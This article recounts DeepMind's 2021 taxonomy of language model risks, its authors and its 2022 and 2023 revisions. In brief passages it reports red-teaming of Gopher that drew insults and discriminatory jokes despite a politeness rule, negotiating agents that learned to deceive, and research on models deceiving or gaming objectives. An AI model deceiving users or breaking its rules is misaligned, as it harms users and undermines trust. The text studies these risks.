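# DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks: its origins, authors and revision

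## How the report was made, and by whom

In December 2021 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a long classification of the ways language models might do harm. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas, ranging from discriminatory speech to environmental damage. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), followed in June 2022 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. It also listed 21 risks in six areas.

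### Language models and GPT-3

A language model (LM) is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words or word pieces. Most LMs that write text work from left to right. Given everything so far, the model produces a probability for each possible next piece, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole passage w of T pieces:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

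During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make batches of text more probable. The model produces a probability distribution over the next piece of text. A separate step builds a sentence by drawing one piece from the distribution, adding it to the text and repeating.

This procedure does not reward a model for being truthful or polite, or even for answering questions. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) show this in *Scaling Language Models* with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter LM. When they gave it only the question "What am I thinking?", one of its continuations read like a diary entry by someone lying awake on a Friday night, which is a reasonable guess at what follows such a question on the web.

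Concern about language models grew as the models got larger. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text. Users could get GPT-3 to do a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's own paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), included a section on broader impacts, which mostly covered deliberate misuse and bias and briefly discussed energy use.

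On 14 October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting without attributing remarks to anyone. Two of the points it records explain much of the urgency. GPT-3 accepts any text as input, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do or everything people might do with it. Some participants also thought the leading developers had perhaps six to nine months before others reproduced their results, which left little time to set norms.

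### The work it builds on

Weidinger and colleagues started in the same autumn as that meeting. By the time they published, several other groups had written about the same dangers, and they present their taxonomy as building on that work.

The workshop summary by Tamkin and colleagues contained more open questions than findings. For instance, participants disagreed about whether machine-written disinformation would be cheaper than paying people to write it, but agreed that the economics needed study. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), was more critical. It tied the dangers to size itself, citing environmental harm and datasets too large to curate, and recommended research directions other than building ever larger models.

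*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) also came from DeepMind, and four of its six authors (Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving) also worked on the taxonomy. The paper is about misspecification, where a designer makes a mistake in setting out what a system should do and the system ends up deceiving or manipulating people, or gaming its objective. It sets aside other problems as complementary, including malicious use, undue trust in a system that talks like a person, worse performance for some groups of speakers, and job losses. All of these appear in the taxonomy nine months later, so in hindsight the list looks like a first sketch of it.

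The broadest of the earlier works was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, which came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in August 2021. It treated large models as a common base for many applications. The DeepMind authors cite it for the idea that LMs may be a "foundational" technology affecting many aspects of life. The Stanford group thanks Gabriel, among others, for feedback.

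In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that there was still no comprehensive taxonomy that could inform a systematic evaluation of language models. They wanted one to support "responsible innovation", the view that developers should anticipate and assess a technology's effects, involve others in doing so, and act on what they learn. The stated aims of the 2021 report are to support decisions in organisations that work on language models, inform public discussion, and guide research groups working on mitigation.

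### Release with Gopher and RETRO

The authors date the work from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. The paper cites the Gopher paper and others from September 2021, so they were still adding to it in September or later. DeepMind was developing the Gopher model during the same period; Rae and colleagues date its training dataset to November 2020.

DeepMind published the report on 8 December 2021, together with the Gopher paper and a second technical paper. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, the second paper, by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), described RETRO, a model that searches a database of two trillion tokens (words or word pieces) for passages similar to the text so far and uses them to predict what comes next. RETRO had 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 but performed about as well on the Pile, a large collection of text.

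In the company's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) present the three papers as a sequence of a model, its risks and a partial remedy. They write that RETRO builds on both Gopher and the taxonomy, since it reduces the energy used in training and makes it easier to trace an output to its sources in the training text. The energy saving is only loosely connected to the taxonomy, because Weidinger and colleagues had decided to leave training out of the 2021 report and mentioned its energy use only in passing. The connection through tracing sources is stronger, and by 2022 they were listing retrieval among the possible mitigations for misinformation. Rae, Irving and Weidinger also call the taxonomy "comprehensive", although the 2021 report had described it as "initial".

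Journalists covered the papers as a set. Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* summarised each in turn and introduced the taxonomy by saying that the technology's risks "aren't going anywhere". Kahn (2021), Fortune's AI editor, noted in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that some linguists and AI researchers had called on companies to stop building large language models. Kahn wrote that DeepMind "tried to inoculate itself against this criticism" by publishing its ethics team's paper alongside Gopher.

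It is unclear from the dates whether that is fair. The project began more than a year before the release, so it was not a late addition made for the press. But the text was largely finished in the summer, and DeepMind published it on the day it announced the model, as one would expect if the company wanted people to read the two together, whatever its motive.

In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues measured toxicity and several kinds of bias in their model, but did not try to cover every harm. They refer readers to the 2021 report for "an over-arching taxonomy of harms" and for the harms specific to dialogue. They argue that developers can often deal with harms better "downstream", when adapting a model to a particular use, than during initial training. Mistakes are quicker to correct at that stage, and what counts as safe depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid toxic language,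 for example, while a translation system may need to preserve it. They concede that this is an empirical claim. If downstream mitigation fails in practice, the mistakes remain until someone trains the next model.

### The authors

All 23 authors list DeepMind as an affiliation. Three also list a university: Myra Cheng (California Institute of Technology), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (University of Toronto) and Abeba Birhane (University College Dublin). Weidinger and colleagues describe themselves as a large group with varied disciplinary backgrounds, but the title page doesn't give their disciplines.

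Kahn identifies Weidinger and Gabriel, the first and last authors, as members of DeepMind's AI ethics team. Engineers also worked on the report. Eleven of its 23 authors also co-wrote the Gopher paper, whose list of contributions shows what some of them did. Irving, the only person named on all three papers, worked on the model's design and training. William Isaac worked on measuring distributional bias, which shows up only over many outputs. Weidinger helped write the model and data cards, which are standard documentation sheets. Irving, Isaac, Weidinger and Gabriel all contributed to the Gopher paper's discussion section. Jack Rae, that paper's first author, commented on drafts of the taxonomy.

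Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should do this work because only a few groups had access to raw LMs, training one took rare skills and a great deal of computing power, and research could turn into products quickly. Outsiders were therefore badly placed to assess the risks, and the paper concludes that much of the responsibility falls on the organisations that build the models. The argument is partly persuasive, but it also meant that the people who drew up the list worked for a company with a stake in the technology. They say openly that they see "tremendous potential" in it.

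The 2022 paper has the same 23 names in a different order. Jonathan Uesato moves from fifth place to second, John Mellor moves from second to sixth, and several others shift by a few places. Weidinger stays first, and Sean Legassick, Irving and Gabriel keep the last three places. Unlike the Gopher paper, neither version has a list of contributions, so readers cannot tell from the order who did what.

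### How they found the risks

The two versions describe the method differently. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues say they collected potential risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics and natural language processing, as well as from sociotechnical studies (work on how technology and society interact), analyses by civil society organisations and news reports. They then added risks from their own experience and expertise.

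Weidinger and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that they began with horizon-scanning workshops and discussions among researchers at DeepMind. Horizon scanning is a structured group exercise for spotting possible future problems early. They wanted to find risks that had already appeared in language models as well as risks that had not. They then reviewed the literature in depth to deepen their understanding and check for gaps, and afterward grouped the risks by common underlying themes.

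The accounts are compatible, but the second gives more weight to ideas from people inside one company. Neither gives the number of workshops, the attendees or the search terms for the literature review, so a reader cannot repeat the exercise or tell whether each of the 21 risks came from a workshop or the literature.

A method like this can bring together concerns scattered across fields whose members seldom read each other's work, and it can identify a risk before anyone has data on it. It cannot establish how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, so the taxonomy gives no probabilities and does not rank risks by severity. The six areas are not numbered in order of importance. The authors mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" according to whether there is evidence of it. They acknowledge that benchmarks or assessment frameworks existed for only some of the areas they reviewed,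 and that researchers did not typically analyse LMs for many of the risks on the list.

The other weakness is in who took part. Weidinger and colleagues call the report "a deeply collaborative effort within our own research organisation" and say that it will need more expertise and perspectives. They hold that responsible innovation requires dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, but leave work with external partners and communities for the future. They also write that the expertise to recognise a harmful stereotype often comes from the lived experience of the group it targets, and that some local stereotypes may only come to light through ethnographic work. By that reasoning, a workshop of DeepMind staff and a reading list would be most likely to miss harmful stereotypes. The 2022 paper repeats the call for more perspectives and suggests interviews and case studies as ways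 to extend the taxonomy.

### What the authors left out

The taxonomy covers the risks of operating LMs, not those of training them. It therefore excludes the working conditions of the people who label data, the supply chains behind the hardware, and most of the environmental harm from training. The authors do trace several harms of operation to the text a model learned from. There was a case for looking at operation, at least for energy. The authors cite an Amazon Web Services claim that running models accounted for 90% of cloud demand for machine learning, and note that the energy used to run LMs had received less attention than the energy used to train them.

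The taxonomy also excludes risks that depend on a specific application, with general conversational agents as the main exception. The 2022 paper gives psychotherapy chatbots as an example of what it does not cover.

The authors considered only text, and left models that combine language with images or robotics to separate assessments. Developers were already building models that went beyond text while the authors worked. Tamkin and colleagues mention that OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 trained on both images and text, shortly after the October 2020 workshop.

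The taxonomy also leaves out benefits. Weidinger and colleagues say that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks, and that they do not attempt one. The taxonomy therefore cannot be used to decide whether language models can be too big, the question Bender and colleagues asked in their subtitle. A reader could accept all 21 entries and still think either that companies should stop building the models or that they should build them carefully.

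The authors exclude risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, or "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art", and any that depend on superintelligence. For some of these longer-term risks, they refer readers to the literature on AI safety, including the paper by Kenton and colleagues. The cut-off therefore rests on a forecast they made in 2020 and 2021 about future progress. They call the report a snapshot in time, and thought they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time.

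## Six risk areas and 21 risks

Weidinger and colleagues give each of their six areas a mechanism, which explains in a sentence how its risks arise, and a list of likely types of harm. The table below paraphrases the mechanisms and takes the risk names from the paper's summary table, with a few shortened or reworded.

| Risk area | Mechanism | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The LM accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust and toxic parts of its training text | 1. Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; 2. Exclusionary norms; 3. Toxic language; 4. Lower performance by social group |
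| II. Information hazards | The LM predicts private or safety-critical information that its training text contains or implies | 5. Leaking private information; 6. Correctly inferring private information; 7. Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
| III. Misinformation harms | The LM gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | 8. Disseminating false or misleading information; 9. Causing material harm through misinformation, e.g. in medicine or law; 10. Nudging or advising users to perform unethical or illegal actions |
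| IV. Malicious uses | People use the LM in order to cause harm | 11. Reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns; 12. Facilitating fraud and impersonation scams; 13. Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use; 14. Illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | An application, such as a chatbot, engages the user directly in conversation | 15. Anthropomorphising systems, leading to overreliance or unsafe use; 16. Creating avenues for exploiting user trust to obtain private information; 17. Reinforcing stereotypes by giving a system an apparent gender or ethnicity |
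| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications built on LMs benefit some groups much more than others | 18. Environmental harms from operating LMs; 19. Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality; 20. Undermining creative economies; 21. Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software and skill constraints |

"Information hazard" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information causes harm. Misinformation is false information that is not intended to mislead. Disinformation is false information created to mislead, which is why the taxonomy lists disinformation campaigns under malicious uses. Anthropomorphising a system means treating it as though it were human.

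### What an entry contains

Most entries begin with a short invented exchange in which a model gives a person a harmful answer. A label then marks the risk as observed or anticipated. The rest of the entry describes the problem, gives examples from research or the news, and often adds further considerations, such as the side effects of a possible fix.

In the entry on exclusionary norms, someone asks the imaginary model what a family is, and it answers that a family is a man and a woman who marry and have children. The authors explain that text carries its writers' norms, so a model that reproduces the text reproduces those norms too. How a system picks its words can make this worse. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 60%. A system that samples from the distribution will say something else 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable option will give that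 answer every time.

Most of the examples in this entry come from related technologies. Software for working out which words in a text refer to the same person typically assumed two genders, so it could match the name Max with "he" or "she" but never with "they". Under further considerations, the authors warn of "value lock-in", where a model keeps the norms from the time it was trained while society's norms change. They also admit a trade-off, since guessing that someone called Ludwig is a Western man will usually be right and is sometimes useful.

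Weidinger and colleagues describe the exchanges as fictitious, but the first one is real. Abid and colleagues had given GPT-3 the opening of a joke about two Muslims, and the model continued it with a shooting at a cartoon contest in Texas. The entries in area VI have no exchanges because Weidinger and colleagues thought a question and answer would express those risks badly.

### Why a likely sentence can be false

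The authors give a more detailed argument for how LMs produce misinformation than for how most of the other risks arise. An LM assigns a passage a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These probabilities reflect which words tended to follow which in the training text, and they don't depend on whether the passage is true.

Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". Even if both sentences are true, the model may find "Leila owns a cat" fairly likely, and that may be false. The authors don't do the arithmetic, but it is easy to follow with a very crude model that looks back at no more than two words. Half of the training sentences start with "Leila", so the first factor is 1/2. "Owns" always follows "Leila", and "a" always follows "Leila owns", so the next two factors are both 1. After "owns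 a" the training text has "car" once and "cat" once, so each gets 1/2:

p(Leila owns a cat) = 1/2 · 1 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4

The model gives the same probability to "Leila owns a car". A modern LM uses much more of the preceding text and could link Leila to her car. But a model that only repeated combinations from its training text could not write anything new, and the cat comes from recombining that text.

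So training a model only on true sentences would not be enough, and real training text also contains novels, jokes and deliberate lies. False statements such as "pigs fly" can be common, and changing a single word can make a true statement false. The authors cite Kassner and Schütze, who found that two earlier language models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". They also cite work showing that GPT-3 often named a common entity, such as America, when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

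Their last argument is that a statement's truth can depend on context. "Obama is president" was true in 2015 and is false now, so the words alone aren't enough to tell whether it is true. The authors think this arguably puts a theoretical limit on models that learn only from text. The argument is weaker when a prompt includes the date or a relevant document, because the model then gets the missing context as text.

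They conclude that making models larger will not fully solve the problem. Lin and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in 2021, when larger models did worse on a test of false claims.

Newer evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, argued that grading without penalizing wrong answers encourages models to guess. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

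This rate is not a share of all answers. A model that gets 60% of the questions right and guesses on half of the rest gives false answers to 20% of the questions. A low rate doesn't show wide knowledge, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and the highest accuracy was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's net score, which subtracts points for wrong guesses, was 43.

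The prediction has held as worded, since the leading models still state falsehoods. A small model had the lowest hallucination rate, which suggests that declining to answer matters a great deal at any size. But these results do not isolate the effect of scale, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

### Is a more accurate model more dangerous?

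Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may pose a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely on it heavily and to suffer worse consequences when it is wrong.

That would take a very large difference in reliance. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not the authors' own, makes harm equal to reliance times error rate. Let R be the number of answers that people act on without checking. The 99% model then does more harm only if

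R₉₉ · 0.01 > R₅₀ · 0.50, or R₉₉ > 50 · R₅₀

So people must rely on the better model more than 50 times as much. This is possible, since they would soon learn to check a model that is wrong half the time, or stop using it. If they acted without checking on 1% of its answers and 60% of the better model's, their reliance on the better model would be 60 times as great. People may also trust the better model with more important questions. If each of its mistakes did five times as much damage, reliance on it would need to be only more than ten times as great.

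But once people act on almost every answer, reliance can hardly rise further, so gains in accuracy reduce the harm. Going from 99% to 99.9% would cut it to about a tenth. The authors leave out benefits, and so does the formula. At exactly 50 times the reliance, the two models do equal harm, but people act on 99 times as many correct answers from the better one, so a company would be foolish to prefer the 50% model on these grounds. The authors give no measurements of reliance to support the comparison, so it is best read as a reason to study how people use accurate models.

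### Where the areas overlap

The authors divide the areas by several criteria. Areas I to III mostly concern whether the output is unjust, true but sensitive, or false. Area IV depends on the user's intent, area V on the type of application, and area VI on the effect on society. A single event can therefore belong in more than one area.

The authors give the example of a user who asks which members of parliament would be most likely to accept a bribe for passing a favourable law. They classify this as an information hazard because the danger lies in a correct inference, perhaps from past voting records. The user's intent to commit a crime would also make it a malicious use. The authors recognise the connection and refer readers to their entry on fraud and manipulation.

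Other examples are just as hard to place. In the entry on anthropomorphism, an anxious user asks for help and the imaginary chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. That false claim could hurt someone, so it would also fit under misinformation. The authors file a truthful answer about suicide methods under information hazards, but they put a GPT-3 medical chatbot that told a fictitious patient to kill themselves under misinformation. The person at risk and the response the system should have given are much the same in both cases.

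Some risks also fit their area's mechanism poorly. The taxonomy attributes Area I risks to models accurately reflecting natural speech, but a model performs badly in Czech mainly because it was trained on too little Czech text. Area VI risks are attributed to applications that favour some groups, but a data centre uses the same electricity and water whoever benefits.

Listing the same danger under two areas does no harm to readers who use the list to check that they have thought of everything. It is a bigger problem for anyone counting incidents by area, who would need a rule for assigning each incident to one area or would have to count some incidents more than once.

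Overlap can also help developers find a remedy. In the bribery case, they could limit what the model infers about individuals or restrict who has access to it, and the two areas draw attention to different options.

### Points of origin

Weidinger and colleagues also trace the risks to their points of origin, the stages at which they arise. They name six:

- the choice of training data, from which biased, toxic and private text enters the model;
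- weak robustness, which lets a model reveal private text from its training data;
- the formal structure and training process, which make it easier to mirror associations in language than to represent truth;
- the computational cost of training and running the model, which drives environmental harm;
- the intended use, as with scams or surveillance;
- the accessibility of applications, which affects who benefits.

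These stages don't match the six areas one to one. For instance, private data leaks come from both the choice of data and weak robustness. The list of stages doesn't mention area V, although in their abstract the authors attribute those risks partly to training objectives and product design.

Knowing where a risk starts suggests where to intervene, but the authors say it is only a partial guide. There are usually several ways to reduce a risk, and one further downstream may be more practical. For example, the most direct way to address leaks of private data is to remove the data before training, but this may be impractical with huge amounts of text scraped from the web. A developer could also train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model, or restrict what people may use the finished model for. The authors recommend combining such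 measures.

A remedy for one risk can also make another worse. The authors cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language made models work less well for marginalised groups, partly because toxicity detectors wrongly flag more of what those groups write. A developer who looked only at the origin of toxic language could miss this side effect.

Who should act also depends on the risk. A product designer can stop a voice assistant from presenting itself as a submissive woman, but misinformation also depends on the society in which people use the model, so the authors want policymakers and civil society involved.

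### Objections to the classification

The main practical objection is that categories this broad cannot show how risky a particular product is. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, call taxonomies of this kind "invaluable" for mapping harms but "too broad" for individual risk assessments. They point out that false statements may be a high risk when people ask a model about politics and a low one when they use it for creative writing.

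Derczynski and colleagues propose an alternative, a set of "risk cards". Each card describes one risk, who it could harm and what has to happen before it does harm, and includes some sample prompts and outputs. They build on the taxonomy by reprinting all 21 risks with reference codes and asking the writer of each card to say where the risk belongs, which can be in more than one category or none.

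Weidinger and colleagues define a risk as the likelihood that a hazard becomes harmful, together with its impact. They don't estimate likelihoods, so by that definition most of the 21 entries are hazards or harms rather than risks.

In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) studied 35 incidents involving synthetic speech and found existing taxonomies hard to adapt. They argue that general taxonomies, including DeepMind's, are difficult to extend or compare because they lack a framework that makes the choice of categories explicit. DeepMind's use of mixed criteria to define its six areas supports this criticism.

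Hutiri and colleagues instead look at how people come to be harmed. A person may be the subject of a speech generator, interact with it, suffer because of it or be excluded from it. In "swatting" attacks, for example, callers use synthetic voices to get armed police sent to an innocent person's home. The police interact with the speech generator, and the victim suffers because of it, perhaps without ever hearing the voice.

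They also remark that a later, revised taxonomy by Weidinger and others emphasises harms from users' interaction with language models. This would describe the 2021 version poorly, because people can suffer the disinformation, surveillance or job losses it covers without ever having used a model.

Sorting harms by a single criterion would not remove the overlaps. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether they affect individuals, society or the biosphere. In its review, 71 papers on bias and prejudice count under both individual and social impacts. The paper doesn't directly criticise the 2021 classification.

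The classification serves some of the authors' stated aims better than others. A broad list suits public discussion, and dividing it into 21 risks gives researchers problems they can work on separately. The objection from Derczynski and colleagues applies most strongly to decisions about a specific product, although the authors had largely set application-specific risks aside. A company releasing a medical chatbot could use the list to decide what to investigate, but it would still have to find out who will use the chatbot, how often it gives bad advice and whether anyone will check that advice.

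## What the 2022 conference version changed

The authors cut most of the 2021 report's examples and discussion to fit the taxonomy into the 2022 paper's 16 pages. They also renamed two areas, merged or split several risks, and wrote new passages on evidence and remedies.

### The names and the count

The 2022 conference version renamed two of the six areas. Area I changed from "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" to "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and Area VI changed from "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" to "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". The table counts each risk that has its own heading in the body of the text.

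| Risk area (2022 name) | Risk headings in 2021 | Risk headings in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | 4 | 4 |
| II. Information Hazards | 3 | 2 |
| III. Misinformation Harms | 3 | 2 |
| IV. Malicious Uses | 4 | 4 |
| V. Human-Computer Interaction Harms | 3 | 4 |
| VI. Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 20 |

By this count the 2022 paper has 20 risks, although Weidinger and colleagues say there are 21 in the abstract and the introduction. They don't explain the difference.

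The 2021 report had one entry for leaking private information, one for inferring it, and one for other secrets, such as a military strategy, whether leaked or inferred. The 2022 paper has only two entries, one for leaks and one for inferences. This division is more useful because, as Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021, leaks and inferences look alike to the victim but have different causes. A leak happens because the model has stored some of its training text, so the remedy may be technical. An inference needs no stored data about the person, and preventing it may mean restricting what an application does. The new division isn't perfect, since the warning that models might one day piece together military secrets is now listed under leaks.

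In the merger, the 2022 paper also dropped two of the hardest cases in the report, the question about suicide methods and the one about bribing members of parliament. Both had been in the entry on other secrets.

The 2022 version merged the misinformation entry on leading users into unethical or illegal acts into the entry on material harm. In area V, the 2021 entry on exploiting trust had covered both drawing private information out of people and manipulating them. The 2022 version gives manipulation its own entry and cites an experiment in which two software agents learned to negotiate in ordinary language and began to deceive each other, though nobody had designed them to.

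The 2022 version renamed "Toxic language" to "Hate speech and offensive language" and removed sexually explicit content from the list of what that category includes. It also removed the word "weapons" from the heading on code generation and cut a passage about autonomous weapons, but the appendix still lists "weaponisation" among the harms from malicious use.

### Evidence and remedies

The shorter conference version drops the 17 sample dialogues, the reader's guide, and the separate discussion of points of origin. It adds a passage on evidence and another on mitigation under each observed risk. Anticipated risks have a shorter description and neither passage. An appendix table lists mitigations and evidence for each area.

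Many of the suggested remedies are specific. To counter exclusionary norms, a developer could fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) with good answers to sensitive questions. The model might then answer a question about what makes a person beautiful, for example, by saying that beauty is subjective. For medical or legal questions, the developer could have the model decline to answer. For disinformation, the main remedy is to limit and monitor access. Weidinger and colleagues also mention detection, and cite a study in which the best detector of fake news written by a model called Grover was Grover itself.

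Setting out remedies this way makes it easier to see where one measure could help with several risks. The authors list retrieval, the method behind RETRO, as a remedy for outdated norms, false statements and energy use. They also note that developers had fine-tuned only small models with differential privacy, and that nobody had established whether it would work for training a large model from scratch on web text.

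The appendix has a column for evidence from large-scale LMs, but one of the works cited there is a 2007 article about virtual women in online customer service, published long before any such model existed. Anyone using the column as a list of demonstrated failures would have to check each reference.

### What the Gopher tests added

The new evidence includes results from Gopher. Rae and colleagues gave it openings such as "The Christian person could", changed only the religion, and had a classifier score the tone of what the model wrote next. They did the same for race, country and occupation, and the text was noticeably more negative for some groups. They also compared how probable male and female words were after an opening that named an occupation.

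The 2022 paper gives each of these results one sentence and leaves out how sensitive the gender measurement was to small changes in method. Changing "was" to "is" in the opening altered the trend, and the bias was much smaller when Rae and colleagues counted only the words "male" and "female". A separate test supports the general finding, since Gopher was considerably worse at working out whom a pronoun referred to when a sentence went against occupational stereotypes. There is therefore good evidence that Gopher had a gender bias, though any single figure for its size deserves little trust.

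The 2022 paper revised the 2021 version's position on how model size affects misinformation. The 2021 version cited Lin and colleagues' finding that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of false claims. Rae and colleagues ran the same test on the Gopher family and found the opposite, with scores improving between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters. The 2022 paper cites their work to support the view that larger models are, on balance, better at factual questions. It lists larger size among the remedies for misinformation, but warns that size alone will probably not be enough.

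The 2022 version also dropped the comparison between a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right half the time. It makes the milder claim that better answers on some tasks may lead people to believe a model's mistakes on others. This is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on people relying on the more accurate model fifty times as much.

### From "initial" to "comprehensive"

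In 2022 the authors dropped the word "initial" and called the taxonomy "comprehensive", a word the company's announcement had already used. The list of risks barely changed. They added an account of their workshops and literature review, and removed the admission that they had probably missed risks that would emerge only with time. They still describe the taxonomy as "an evolving framework" and expect it to grow.

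The exclusions are largely the same as before, so the claim can apply only to text models in operation. Even for those, the authors didn't test the list's coverage, for instance by checking it against a record of incidents, so "initial" was the more accurate word.

### Early or downstream mitigation

Both versions argue, in nearly identical words, that much of the responsibility for these risks falls on the organisations that build LMs. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues add the reason that developers may deal with some risks more effectively during early research and training than during product development. Their example is harm from the training data, including some of the risks in area I. If they are right, a company that builds a product on someone else's finished model is badly placed to fix these problems, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever trained the model.

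This seems to contradict the Gopher paper, which favours dealing with many harms downstream. Rae and colleagues cite the speed of correction and the differences between applications, and add that one application may use the same model in two roles. A chatbot, for example, could use it to write replies and to check them for toxicity. The replies should not contain toxic language, but the model needs exposure to such language to detect it, so removing toxic text from the training data can make the model worse at checking. Fine-tuning separately for each role avoids this problem.

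The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rae and colleagues name two problems that developers can tackle during initial training: leaks of private information, and weaker performance for some languages and social groups. The second problem is in area I, so the papers agree on that risk. The 2022 paper also recommends several downstream measures against toxic language, such as filtering the model's outputs. Both papers qualify their claims, and they share several authors. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the difference matters most for stereotypes and toxic language.

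The Gopher experiments give some support to each side. When Rae and colleagues gave the models toxic prompts, larger models generally responded with more toxic text. But when they set up a dialogue with an instruction to be respectful, polite and inclusive, toxicity no longer rose with size. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so this result supports the case for downstream measures.

In related work, however, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to generate hostile questions, and the instructed model responded by insulting the user and reciting discriminatory jokes from its training data. Sometimes it stated the rule before breaking it. The model could not have recited those jokes from memory if the developers had removed them before training, which is a point in favour of acting early. But Rae and colleagues warn that filtering can also accidentally remove text by or about marginalised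 groups.

Their dialect test supports early action more clearly. They measured how well the models predicted tweets in African American English and in English more typical of white Americans. Every model did worse on the African American tweets. Larger models improved on both sets at about the same rate, so the gap remained. Closing it probably requires better training data rather than a larger model.

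Neither paper compares early and downstream measures against the same risk at the same cost, so it makes sense to use both for toxic language and stereotypes.

### The 2023 revision

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, October 2023) reworked the areas to cover systems that produce images, audio and video as well as text. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and six had worked on the original taxonomy. They also drew on other groups' lists, and say they did not intend the result as novel research. They needed the list to find out which risks had tests.

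A system that combines media can do harm in ways that a text model cannot. For example, the authors note that the caption "these smell bad" is harmless next to a picture of a skunk but may be harassment next to a picture of a group of people. They still found that the broad areas of harm carried over from text. Their list follows, with some names shortened.

| Area in 2023 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Representation & Toxicity Harms | Unfair representation; unfair distribution of capabilities; toxic content |
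| Misinformation Harms | Spreading false beliefs; erosion of trust in public information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Information & Safety Harms | Privacy infringement; dissemination of dangerous information |
| Malicious Use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats |
| Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Violation of personal integrity; persuasion and manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation and exploitation |
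| Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms | Unfair distribution of benefits; environmental damage; inequality and precarity; undermining creative economies; exploitative data sourcing |

The 2022 version also lists 21 risks, but not all are the same. The biggest change is that the old area V, on harms from chatbots and similar applications, was replaced by one on harm to people's autonomy and integrity from any kind of system. The new area keeps manipulation and overreliance but drops the entry on giving assistants a gender or ethnicity. It adds entries on deepfakes that use someone's likeness without consent and on the use of artists' work without permission.

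The 2022 version merged stereotypes and exclusionary norms into "unfair representation" and placed defamation among the malicious uses. It restored weapons as part of "security threats" and removed the separate entry for surveillance. It also reversed two exclusions from 2021 by including the effects of developing a model under environmental damage and the treatment of people who label data under data sourcing.

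Weidinger and colleagues then used the list to sort all the safety evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of. Three-quarters tested text output, four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with the narrow question of links between occupations and two genders. Information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic harms had particularly few evaluations. The original authors had complained in 2021 that benchmarks existed for only some of their areas, and this was still the case in 2023.

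### Reuse in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The taxonomy also became the starting point for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks taken from existing lists and frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as "best-fit framework synthesis", in which researchers choose an existing framework, sort new material into it and revise the categories where the material doesn't fit.

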